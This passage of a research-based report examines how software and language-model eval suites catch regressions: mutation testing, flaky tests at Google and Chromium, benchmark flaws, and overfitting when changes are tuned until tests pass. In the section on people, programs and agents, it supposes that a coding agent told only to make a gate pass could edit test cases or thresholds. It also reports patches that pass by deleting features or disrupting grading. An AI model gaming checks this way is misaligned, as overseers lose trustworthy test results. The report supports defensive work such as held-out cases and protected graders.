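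The researchers scored each ranking by how quickly a tester working down the list would find the groups with more failures. CASPER beat a random order in every test, by 8% to 34% with one case run per group and by 37% to 46% with four. But running four cases from each of 52 groups takes 208 runs, or 42% of the full suite, and produces a list of places to look, not a release decision.

These gains probably overstate what a new user would get. The researchers tried 12 versions of the method and reported the best one for each change. The choice of version mattered most for the switch between the two Claude models. With three cases per group, the best version scored 0.52 and the worst 0.37, while a random order scored 0.41. A new user wouldn't know which version to pick, and would also need records of earlier changes to train the classifier.

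A more basic problem is that Muse and colleagues labelled a group "regressed" if it had even one more failure than before. Half of the groups had no more than about five to eight cases. They set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied just as much at that setting. If one case in a group passes half the time, it will pass on the old version and fail on the new one in a quarter of comparisons, even if nothing changed.

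The method makes this more likely because it groups cases that all passed in a single run of the old version, and some of those passes were lucky. A group with a perfect score can only stay level or fall, so rerunning the same agent would produce some "regressed" groups. Muse and colleagues report no such rerun. The changes were large, so the broad finding that a better average can hide losses in particular areas is still credible, but the counts in the table's last column include an unknown number of false alarms.

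### Does coverage show that a suite can find faults?

A team that cuts or groups its cases needs a way to tell whether the remaining suite is still good. Software developers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It is easy to measure, and tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. But a test can run a line without checking what it did. Evals have the same weakness. The shop might have 30 conversations about refunds, all graded only for politeness, and none would fail if the assistant stopped issuing refunds.

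Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes it, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small planted fault, such as "greater than" changed to "less than". It then runs the test suite on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. A suite that catches 80 of 100 mutants scores 80%, and each of the 20 it misses points to code that the tests either never run or run without checking the result.

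In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to test how well a suite's coverage predicts its ability to catch faults. They drew 31,000 random suites of various sizes from the existing tests of five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it caught. Larger suites tend to do better on both, which could make coverage look more useful than it is, so they also compared suites with the same number of tests. Among these, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which look at the decisions in the code as well as the lines, predicted fault detection no better. They concluded that coverage can help find untested code but is a poor target for quality.

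Chen and colleagues, a group that included Holmes, disputed this use of suite size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). A developer who wants more coverage writes more tests, and part of the benefit of coverage comes from those extra tests. Holding size fixed removes that part. It also means comparing random suites of, for example, exactly 100 tests, which nobody would build in practice and whose coverage may hardly differ. Chen and colleagues argued that researchers should instead let each suite grow until it meets a given standard, and account for size when they compare the results.

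The two papers address different questions. Writing tests for uncovered code will generally find more faults, as Chen and colleagues argue. But Inozemtseva and Holmes's result suggests that a team can't use coverage to decide which of two suites with 200 tests is better. Teams face this second question whenever they have to drop slow tests to keep a release gate within a time limit.

Researchers now often report both coverage and mutation scores. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reported both for tests that language models wrote for 100 pieces of Python code. The choice of model affected the mutation scores about four times as much as the wording of the prompt did. A team that asks a model to write its tests should therefore check the tests against planted faults before trusting them, whatever their coverage.

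### A planted-fault score for eval suites

In a product built on a language model, faults can be planted outside the code as well as in it. *AgentAssay* lists four places: the prompt, the tools, the model and the context the agent receives. Each mutant, or deliberately altered version, changes only one of these. Changes to the prompt include replacing a key word with a synonym, adding distracting text and cutting instructions short.

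The largest trial so far is Kahani and Bagherzadeh's *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026). They studied ten systems in which several agents pass tasks to each other. They planted 1,084 faults, such as removing a restriction on a tool, sending a request to the wrong tool or deleting a handover between agents. They then ran several test suites on the original and faulty versions, with 29,601 agent runs in total.

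The best of the ordinary suites caught 72% of the faults by the researchers' structural measure and 56% by their safety measure. A reference suite designed to check every rule in each system caught them all. Suites that checked only whether the agent completed its task caught about half of the permission violations. Such suites can miss these violations because an agent with too much access can still do what the customer asked. If the shop's assistant started refunding orders above its limit without approval, each customer would still get the refund and the case would pass.

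Because an agent's results vary between runs, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and took the majority result. Like rerunning failed cases, this can hide intermittent faults. If a fault makes a case fail in 30% of runs, the majority result will be a failure only about 22% of the time.

The ordinary mutation score also relies on the original program passing all its tests every time, so that any failure on a mutant must come from the planted fault. The shop's assistant fails about 20 of its 200 cases on a normal day, and its gate blocks an unchanged prompt about 23% of the time. If the team planted 20 faults that had no effect, the gate would appear to catch four or five of them.

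A useful score for the shop would therefore need to show both how often the gate blocks faulty versions and how often it blocks harmless ones. The team could prepare 20 faulty versions. Some would be missing an instruction, such as the deadline for returns or the rule about handing upset customers to a person. Others would have a broken refund tool or a cheaper model. The team would run these through the gate along with 20 harmless versions, some unchanged and others lightly reworded. If the gate blocked 14 of the faulty versions and 5 of the harmless ones, its catch rate would be 70% and its false-block rate 25%.

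Even then, 20 faults give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Testing 40 versions on 200 cases would also take 8,000 conversations, so it makes sense to do this every few months rather than on every pull request. The list of faults the gate missed may be more useful than the catch rate. If the gate passes the version with no hand-over rule, for example, the team knows to write more cases that test hand-overs.

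The result also depends on which faults the team plants. People tend to think of faults they have already written cases for, which makes a suite look better than it is. The prompt edits in the CASPER trial are a better model than Maiorano's deletion of the safety rules, because developers had made those edits for ordinary reasons and one happened to do harm. A team with a year of history could build its faulty versions from changes it later had to reverse, provided it leaves out any that the suite already has a case for.

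## Experiments: what happens when changes are tuned until the tests pass

A planted fault stays the same however often the gate catches it, but developers usually edit a real change after it is blocked and submit it again. What they do between the block and the eventual pass affects how far we can trust that pass.

### Ways to turn a fail into a pass

The shop's manager added an exception for deadlines to her instruction for shorter replies, and the change then passed the gate. If the assistant now gives the deadline whenever it matters, she has fixed the behaviour, and the score still measures it fairly.

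Suppose, though, that all the failed cases were about shoes, and she had told the assistant to give the deadline whenever a customer returns shoes. Those cases would pass on every rerun, but a customer returning a kettle still wouldn't hear about the deadline. The score would be accurate for the 200 cases but would overestimate how well the assistant handles other customers.

She could also leave the prompt unchanged, rerun the suite until it passes, and keep that result. That score would overstate how well the prompt does even on the 200 cases, and another run would probably give a lower one.

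Finally, she could edit the test, which is sometimes the right thing to do. If the shop has extended its deadline from 14 days to 30, a case that requires "14 days" is wrong, and correcting it makes the score fairer. The team then needs to rerun the old prompt on the corrected case before comparing versions. But deleting a sound case because the new prompt fails it makes the score a worse measure. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the score, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the prompt works.

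### How much luck adds to a score

If every case in the shop's suite passes 90% of the time, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The highest of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five runs of an unchanged prompt will score about 92.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. Picking the best run also lets more harmful changes through, as rerunning a blocked gate does.

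Choosing the best of several different prompts is more defensible, because some may really be better. If the true pass rates of five wordings also have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. In one experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), choosing among five new variants on validation data worked significantly better than accepting each new prompt unchecked. Checking a single variant before accepting it did not significantly improve results. The benefit seems to have come more from having several prompts to choose from than from rejecting bad ones.

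### Programs that search for a passing patch

The clearest evidence on fitting changes to known tests comes from automatic program repair. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It generates many edited versions of the program, runs the tests on them, and accepts a version that passes every test. GenProg, a widely studied tool, deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, then recombines edits from the versions that pass more tests.

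*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that researchers had reported for three such tools. The benchmark counted 105 defects in real software, including the PHP and Python languages, but 36 of these were deliberate changes in behaviour.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a patch that really passes the tests | With a correct patch |
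|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | (new tool) | 27 | 3 |

GenProg produced several patches for some defects. Of its 414 patches, 110 actually passed the tests and 5 were correct. Many of those that failed the tests had been accepted because of faulty grading. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever image it produced.

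Better grading would not have solved the main problem, which was that 104 of the 110 passing patches amounted to removing a single piece of functionality. Typically, one test exercised a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty safety check and brought back a known security hole. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how little such passes meant. It did at least as well as the other tools.

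An eval suite can have the same gap. If the shop's only test case about refund dates checks that the assistant doesn't give a wrong date, an assistant instructed never to mention dates will pass.

The researchers then corrected the test scripts, added cases that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added cases to catch those, it produced none. The stronger suite stopped the false passes but didn't lead to any more correct repairs, perhaps because GenProg's limited edits could rarely produce one. Another tool's range of edits included correct patches for 20 of the defects, while GenProg's included correct patches for only 3 of those 20.

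Allowing more kinds of edit enlarges the search, which can also make correct patches harder for a tool to identify. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes this trade-off. In the search spaces of GenProg and similar tools, wrong patches that passed the tests far outnumbered correct ones.

### Scoring the patches on a second suite

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured overfitting with tests withheld from the repair tools. They collected 998 faulty student submissions to six short assignments in a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite of 6 to 9 tests from the assignment's description. The researchers created the other, with 6 to 10 tests that together covered every branch of a model solution, and generated most of those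 tests with a tool.

In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) tried to repair 778 of the programs using the instructor's tests. The researchers gave each tool the full suite or a random quarter, half or three-quarters of it, and made 20 attempts at each combination. GenProg found at least one passing patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. With the full suite, the median patch from either tool passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones.

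One student's program was meant to return the median of three numbers. It passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. When the researchers gave GenProg the generated tests, it found a patch that passed all six. The patched program passed only five of the instructor's tests. It returned 8 instead of 6 when given 6, 2 and 8.

Larger suites led to better patches for both tools, although the number of tests explained only a small part of the variation. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches tuned to the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches tuned to the generated tests did on the instructor's. This suggests that tests written from a description of what users need are harder to satisfy by accident, though the instructor's suite may just have been harder to pass.

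When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. Release gates may carry the same risk, since the products they check usually pass most of their cases already.

The students had also written their programs with feedback from the instructor's tests. The course's grading system told them only how many tests they had passed, and they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Their final programs fell short on the held-out tests too, and the researchers found no significant difference between the students' programs and the tools' patches. However, every student received this feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of tuning from ordinary beginners' mistakes.

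### Would a maintainer merge it?

Modern coding models can read a bug report and write new code, which makes them far more capable than GenProg, but their patches can still pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

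Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum and scaled the models' results so that a raw approval rate of 34% counted as 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rate was about 24 points below their test score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

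Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The models had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of producing acceptable patches.

Unlike in program repair, the models in this experiment couldn't see the tests. Much of the gap probably reflects qualities that the tests didn't cover. A model that could rerun visible tests until they passed might do better or worse with the maintainers, depending on whether it used the failures to understand the problem or only to satisfy the tests.

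In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' standards into the eval. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and specified what they would require before merging a solution. A solution passes only if it meets all the blocking requirements. It also receives a weighted quality score, which is zero if it misses any of them.

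One task calls for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines with the old method. The output was the same, but the solution failed because it would break if someone later changed where the new function sends its messages. A test that checked only the current output would have passed it.

In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's approach tests more of what maintainers care about, but it depends on their individual judgement. The 68% approval rate in METR's study shows how much that judgement can vary, even for patches that a project has already merged.

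### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The cases can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those reviewed. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

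OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI probed three leading models, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details from the task description for some tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

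If a product team's test case accepts only one wording of a correct answer, the easiest way to pass is to fit the prompt to that wording. And if a coding agent can read the team's test cases, it may use the expected answers when it edits the prompt.

### Prompt optimisers

Experiments with automatic prompt optimisers are closer to the shop's situation. One language model rewrites a prompt, another uses it to do the task, and the scores guide the next rewrite. Researchers can compare the gain on the cases used for tuning with the gain on held-out cases.

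Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to revise prompts for two smaller models on tasks that included legal questions, maths and following instructions. Each run had up to three rounds of revision. The 17 runs that produced a new prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases, which the software used both for feedback and to choose the winning prompt. They gained an average of 5.2 points on held-out cases. Validation scores rose in 12 runs, but held-out scores fell in three of those. In a separate experiment, showing the test cases to the optimiser raised its test score from 73.4% to 95.3%.

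These results are encouraging because much of the average gain carried over to new cases. But each validation set had only 14 to 32 cases, so the result of a single run is weak evidence. On one legal task, a prompt gained 12 points on validation, or three of 25 cases, but lost one of 49 cases on the test set.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a larger gap. They used GEPA, an optimiser that shows a language model detailed records of an agent's work and asks it to improve the prompt. The agent researched questions and wrote answers with citations, and other models scored the answers from 0 to 1. The three sets of tasks (24 for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing) had no topics in common. The best prompt raised the validation score by 0.20, from 0.672 to 0.874, but the test score by only 0.08, from 0.702 to 0.781.

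Nearly half of the words in that prompt were memorised answers to training questions, but these didn't raise the score even when the researchers tested the prompt on those same questions. They concluded that the gap came mainly from picking the best of seven candidates using only 24 tasks and an inconsistent judge. If so, the validation score was too high for much the same reason as the score from the shop's best of five runs.

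Other results vary widely. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that the GEPA optimiser tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimiser, found that its instructions could carry over well compared with those from other methods. Tuning on a few dozen cases can produce real improvements, but the tuning score is a poor guide to their size.

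### People, programs and agents

Program repair tools search through far more candidate changes than a person editing a prompt does. Kali had roughly 700 to 1,700 candidate patches for each defect it patched, while a manager might try ten wordings in an afternoon. The manager also knows what the instruction is for, and would probably notice if a new wording stopped the assistant from giving refunds.

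The effect of luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. On the shop's suite, the best of 100 identical runs scores about 5 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 6. A long search is more dangerous because it is more likely to find an edit that reliably passes the known cases but fails on others. GenProg's deletions, for example, would have passed the tests however many times someone reran them.

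However, overfitting can happen without trying many versions. Lumer and colleagues' optimiser had only seven candidates, including the original prompt, yet its validation gain was more than twice its held-out gain. A manager choosing among seven wordings using 24 cases could overfit in the same way.

A coding agent told to make the gate pass can edit a prompt, run the suite, read the failures and try again overnight. Unlike GenProg, it can understand the purpose of a feature, so the 2015 success rates shouldn't be applied to it directly. But if its instructions mention only the gate, it has the same target as a repair tool. The prompt-optimiser experiments are a better comparison, though the optimisers mostly changed prompts and left the tests alone. An agent with permission to edit the whole repository could also change the test cases or the gate's threshold.

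### Held-out cases and other remedies

Held-out cases have the most evidence behind them, because they revealed the overfitting in both the repair and the prompt experiments. They don't prevent overfitting, so a team still has to reject or investigate a change that improves results only on the visible cases. The visible and held-out sets also need to be separate. If the shop has five wordings of the same customer problem, all five belong in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did with each topic.

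Splitting a small suite makes the scores on both parts noisier. If the shop kept 80 of its 200 cases hidden, the hidden score would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points per run, and the score on the other 120 about 2.7. The team would need more cases or repeated runs to tell overfitting from chance. It should also use the hidden set sparingly, since it learns a little about the set from each pass or fail.

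Another remedy is to replace some of the cases regularly, so that changes tuned to the old ones stop helping. New cases can also be faulty. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

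A team that rotates its cases should therefore check each new case before letting it block a release. At Cognition, whoever writes a task also writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid but unusual solution and checks that it passes. None of the experiments here compared a rotating suite with a fixed one, so the benefit of rotation is plausible but unmeasured.

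Teams can also hide the detailed results, but Lumer and colleagues' optimiser did worse on new tasks when it received only one overall score. Its improvements carried over to new tasks when it received separate feedback on each aspect of citation quality. The researchers ran each version only twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students in Smith and colleagues' study also saw only a count of passed tests, and their programs still did poorly on the held-out tests. Both results support giving developers a practice set whose failures they can read, alongside the hidden set.

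A different problem is that someone who wants a change to ship may edit the test. Giving the suite and the change separate owners addresses this, but the program-repair benchmark shows that they should also be separated technically. When GenProg repaired PHP, the patched PHP also ran the script that graded the patch, so a faulty patch could disrupt its own grading. Only 29 of the 196 accepted PHP patches actually passed the tests.

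The shop could run its grader from a protected copy that neither the manager nor her coding agent can edit. She could still propose corrections to test cases, but a colleague would have to approve them. This would slow down legitimate corrections, and the colleague might approve changes without much thought if the team was in a hurry to release. None of the experiments here measured how much this arrangement reduces false passes.

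## Observation: test suites at Google, Mozilla and other software makers

For decades, software companies have required ordinary code changes to pass automated tests, and a few have published records covering years of daily use and millions of tests. Much of this evidence is about flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

### What a red result means

At Google, every test for a project has to pass before a developer can submit a change or release the project. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. Engineers kept fixing flaky tests, but new ones appeared at about the same rate.

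An average project had about 1,000 tests, so at a rate of 1.5%, Micco expected around 15 of them to fail on a typical run. If every test failed by chance 1.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 1,000 would pass less than once in three million runs. For 95% of harmless changes to pass on the first attempt, each test could fail by chance only about once in 20,000 runs.

About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Some of those failures were real, since a flaky test can also fail because someone broke the code. But developers had good reason to doubt a new failure, and Micco wrote that it was "quite common to ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests". He compared the developers to airline pilots who ignore an alarm after too many false warnings.

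A year later, *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) reported that 63,000 of 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a single week. Of the tests that engineers had labelled small, 0.5% were flaky that week, compared with 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones. Flakiness also rose with memory use and program size, which don't depend on anyone's label. Size explained much of the bad reputation of certain testing tools. For example, about 10% of the tests that used one popular tool for controlling a web browser were flaky, but those tests also tended to be large.

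Newer figures come from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, analyzed 10,000 consecutive builds from 2022. Every build had at least one flaky test, and the average was 178. About 99% of the 1.85 million failures came from tests that passed when the system ran them again.

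Other published rates vary widely, partly because companies count different things. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, in *De-Flake Your Tests*, collected several of them.

| Where | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Changes from pass to fail that involved a flaky test | about 84% |
| Google, over 15 months | Test failures due to flaky tests | 4.56% |
| Microsoft (Windows and Dynamics) | Test failures due to flaky tests (estimate) | 5% |
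| Travis CI, a hosted build service | Test failures due to flaky tests | 13% |
| Pivotal | Failures of the whole suite that involved flaky tests (estimate) | almost half |
| Chromium, 2022 | Test failures that disappeared on a rerun | 99% |

Google's two figures may both be right. A really broken test fails on every run until a developer fixes it, so it can add hundreds of failures to the total but only one change from pass to fail. The 84% figure is closer to what a developer faces when a test that passed yesterday fails today.

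### Rerunning the failures

The usual response is to run the failed test again. Chromium's system reruns the test up to five times, and if it passes once, the system labels it flaky and lets the build pass. Developers at Google can mark a test as flaky, after which it counts as failed only if it fails three times in a row. Mozilla's *Understanding Treeherder Results*, a guide to the dashboard for Firefox tests, advises developers to rerun every failure before investigating any of them.

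Reruns take time and computing power. In Micco's example, a developer breaks a 15-minute test that someone has marked as flaky, and doesn't find out for 45 minutes. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites an estimate that reruns of flaky tests take up to 16% of computing resources. It also describes a bias in how developers read results. They take a pass as a sign that nothing broke and a failure as a reason to try again, so they don't recheck a test that passed by luck.

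In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of open-source Java projects 4,000 times each to study how many reruns are enough. They found 107 flaky tests across 26 suites. The median failure rate of these tests was below 0.5%, but on average 5.4% of a suite's runs contained at least one flaky failure, and in the worst suite half of the runs did.

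Lam and colleagues then measured each test's longest streak of failures. For 87.8% of the tests, the streak was five or fewer, so five reruns would always have produced a pass. Seven reruns would have been enough for 90.6%, but the remaining ten tests had each failed at least 49 times in a row. The researchers therefore recommended at most five reruns, half the number Google had reported using.

Tests can fail in long streaks because failures on the same machine often share a cause. In one suite, three tests each reserved a network port on every run and never released it. After about 50 rounds they had used up all 152 ports, and every later run failed until the researchers switched to a fresh machine. Eval failures can share a cause too. If the shop's test database is overloaded, a refund case that fails once will probably fail again a minute later, and five failures in a row will look like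 proof of a fault in the new prompt.

### Quarantine and what it hides

Google also has a tool that monitors flaky tests and automatically quarantines the worst ones so that they no longer block changes. The tool files a bug report for each quarantined test so that developers can fix it. Micco warned that quarantine could easily mask a real race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

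Ziftci and Cavalcanti describe a similar practice, in which a team moves its flaky tests to a separate suite and treats the results as optional. Someone then has to notice when a test becomes stable again and move it back. If a test in that suite starts failing every time because of a real fault, the failure can go unnoticed among the others.

A strict quarantine, which ignores every test with a record of flakiness, could have hidden faults in Chromium. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault by failing every rerun, 897 (38%) had been flaky in at least one other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds (73%), every test that revealed a fault had been flaky in another build, so up to that many builds would have passed under such a quarantine.

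The true loss may be smaller. Haben and colleagues assumed that a test revealed a fault whenever it failed all its reruns, but they acknowledge that some of these tests may have been flaky. If even one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million flaky failures in the data had lasted through all the reruns, it would have produced about 1,800 false "faults". The long streaks that Lam and colleagues reported make that plausible.

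Haben and colleagues also tried to separate flaky failures from real ones with a machine-learning model that recognised flaky tests by the words in their code. When the model labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but flaky failures were so common that labelling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. The model mislabelled 76% of the real failures as flaky. A version trained on individual failures mislabelled only 20% of the real failures, but it labelled about 9% of the flaky ones as real, which produced roughly 19,000 false alarms in this data.

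### Scoring tests instead of sorting them

A test's failure history is more informative than a label of flaky or not flaky. Google's Flakiness Scorer estimates how likely each flaky test is to fail by chance, giving more weight to recent runs. Apple scored tests by how often their results flipped and how unpredictable those results were. According to Haben and colleagues, Apple used this score to cut flakiness by 44% with less than a 1% loss in fault detection. That is much better than the Chromium figures would suggest, perhaps because a ranking lets a company deal with the worst tests and keep those that have flaked only once or twice.

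A score also affects how seriously a developer should take a failure. Suppose 1% of changes break a feature and its test always fails when they do. If the test also fails by chance 0.5% of the time, a failure points to a real fault about 67% of the time. If it fails by chance 20% of the time, that drops to about 5%.

In 2018 Mark Harman and Peter O'Hearn, then both at Facebook, argued that developers should assume all tests are flaky. If so, a test result is evidence about a change, and developers should ask how to learn the most from a limited number of runs. Facebook later built a score that estimates how likely a test is to fail on code it could also pass. Language model evals need this approach from the start, because few of their cases will pass every time.

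### Fixing the cause

Ziftci and Cavalcanti built a tool at Google to help developers find out why a test is flaky. It runs the test 50 times and records which lines of code each run executes. For each failing run, it finds the passing run that followed the same path the longest, then shows the developer the first line where the two differ. The researchers tried it on 83 flaky tests that developers had already fixed. Two engineers from other teams looked only at the tool's reports, and in 68 cases (82%) the reports led them to the fix.

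Getting developers to use the reports was harder. The tool posted 8,182 notices in Google's code-review system, but developers viewed them only 501 times. The tool skipped tests that rarely flaked, because producing even one failure would have taken too many runs.

It makes sense to repair the flakiest tests first. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reported that most flaky tests had failed fewer than ten times and only 0.4% had failed 100 times or more, so the company concentrated on that 0.4%. A team with a limited budget for repairing evals could likewise rank its cases by how often they fail intermittently.

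### Restarted and ignored builds

In a survey reported in *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 79% of developers called flaky tests a moderate or serious problem, and 40% dealt with them at least weekly. According to Mozilla's guide, 3–10% of jobs typically fail, most of these failures are intermittent, and developers sometimes mistake a regression for an intermittent failure.

In logs of more than 75 million Travis CI builds, 47% of the failed builds that developers restarted by hand then passed. Some of the first failures may still have been real, since a build with an intermittent fault can pass on the second attempt. Gallaba, Macho and colleagues (2018) point out that a passing build can also contain failing or skipped jobs that developers overlooked or chose to ignore.

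These figures don't measure how often an ignored failure later harmed users. But the habit of ignoring failures could easily carry over to eval gates like the shop's, where most blocks may be false alarms.

### Firefox: failing tests and crash reports

Very few studies connect test results with what happened to users. Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, did this for Firefox, whose developers often released builds with failing tests. They compared each build's test results with the number of crash reports users sent in, for both beta builds, which volunteers try early, and production builds, which go to everyone else. They also separately examined flaky tests and tests that had often failed in the past.

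| Builds | Median crash reports, beta | Median crash reports, production |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 2 | 2 |
| At least one test failed | 508 | 291 |
| At least one flaky test failed | 514 | 234 |
| At least one frequently failing test failed | 585 | 780 |

Rahman and Rigby concluded that ignoring test failures is related to a "dramatic increase" in crash reports. Builds with flaky failures had roughly as many crash reports as builds with failures in general, which is a reason not to dismiss a failure just because the test is flaky. In production, builds with frequently failing tests had 2.7 times as many reports as builds with ordinary failures. Developers may be most inclined to ignore these tests because they have seen them fail so often.

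The gap between 2 crash reports and several hundred doesn't reliably show a difference in quality, because the counts also depend on how many people used each build and for how long. If one user in 500 reports a crash, a build with 1,000 users produces 2 reports, while an equally good build with 254,000 users produces 508. A median of 2 may mean that very few people ran those builds. For its own monitoring, Mozilla planned to track crashes per 1,000 hours of use, separately for each release channel.

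The amount of testing could also distort the comparison. A build that goes through more tests is more likely to have at least one failure, and developers may test a build more heavily when they expect many people to use it. Large changes could cause both failed tests and crashes. Individual computers also add noise. Mozilla's triage notes from 2018 mention several crashes with many reports, all from a single installation.

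Another bias works in the opposite direction. Developers presumably held back builds whose failures looked serious, so the released builds would mostly have had failures that someone considered harmless. Rahman and Rigby suspected that developers screened production builds more carefully, which could explain why flaky failures were associated with fewer crash reports in production than in beta.

The study is therefore good evidence that failing tests and crashes occurred together, but it does not show how many crashes a stricter gate would have prevented. A fairer comparison would use crashes per hour for builds that were released on the same channel at about the same time and put through the same tests. A team with an eval gate could collect similar data by recording every override and comparing complaints per 1,000 conversations before and after each release.

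### MongoDB: from thresholds to change points

Most software tests either pass or fail, but performance tests return a number, such as how many operations a database completes per second. Like eval scores, these numbers vary between runs of the same version. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the database company MongoDB dealt with this variation. It ran thousands of performance tests, most of them every 2 or 24 hours. Results typically varied by less than 10% between runs, but some sensitive tests varied by as much as 20%.

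At first, a MongoDB employee with the title "Build Baron" looked through graphs for drops in performance. People lost concentration, and the number of graphs kept growing, so MongoDB switched to a threshold. The new system compared each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, and raised an alarm if the result differed from any of them by more than 10%. The comparisons with older versions were meant to catch slow declines.

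Up to 99% of MongoDB's alarms were false, depending on how the team counted them. No single threshold could work for every test, because one test's results varied widely without any real change, while another's were so steady that a drop much smaller than the first test's noise was clearly real. A threshold tight enough for the steady test would have constantly flagged the noisy one. MongoDB tried setting a separate threshold for each test, but the system still missed small regressions, attributed others to the wrong code changes and took up a huge amount of staff time.

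MongoDB then adopted change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a whole series of results shifts. Its algorithm tries every way of splitting the series into "before" and "after", with m results on one side and n on the other, and gives each split a score:

(m × n ÷ (m + n)) × (2 × average gap between the sides − average gap within "before" − average gap within "after")

Suppose a test returns 100, 102, 98, 100, 94, 96, 92 and 94. No result is more than 10% below any other, so a 10% threshold would not raise an alarm. But when the algorithm splits the series in the middle, the average gap between a result on the left and one on the right is 6, while the average gap within each side is only 2. The score is 2 × (2 × 6 − 2 − 2) = 16, and every other split scores less than 8. The algorithm then shuffles the results many times to see how often chance produces such a high score. If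 it rarely does, the algorithm repeats the search on each side.

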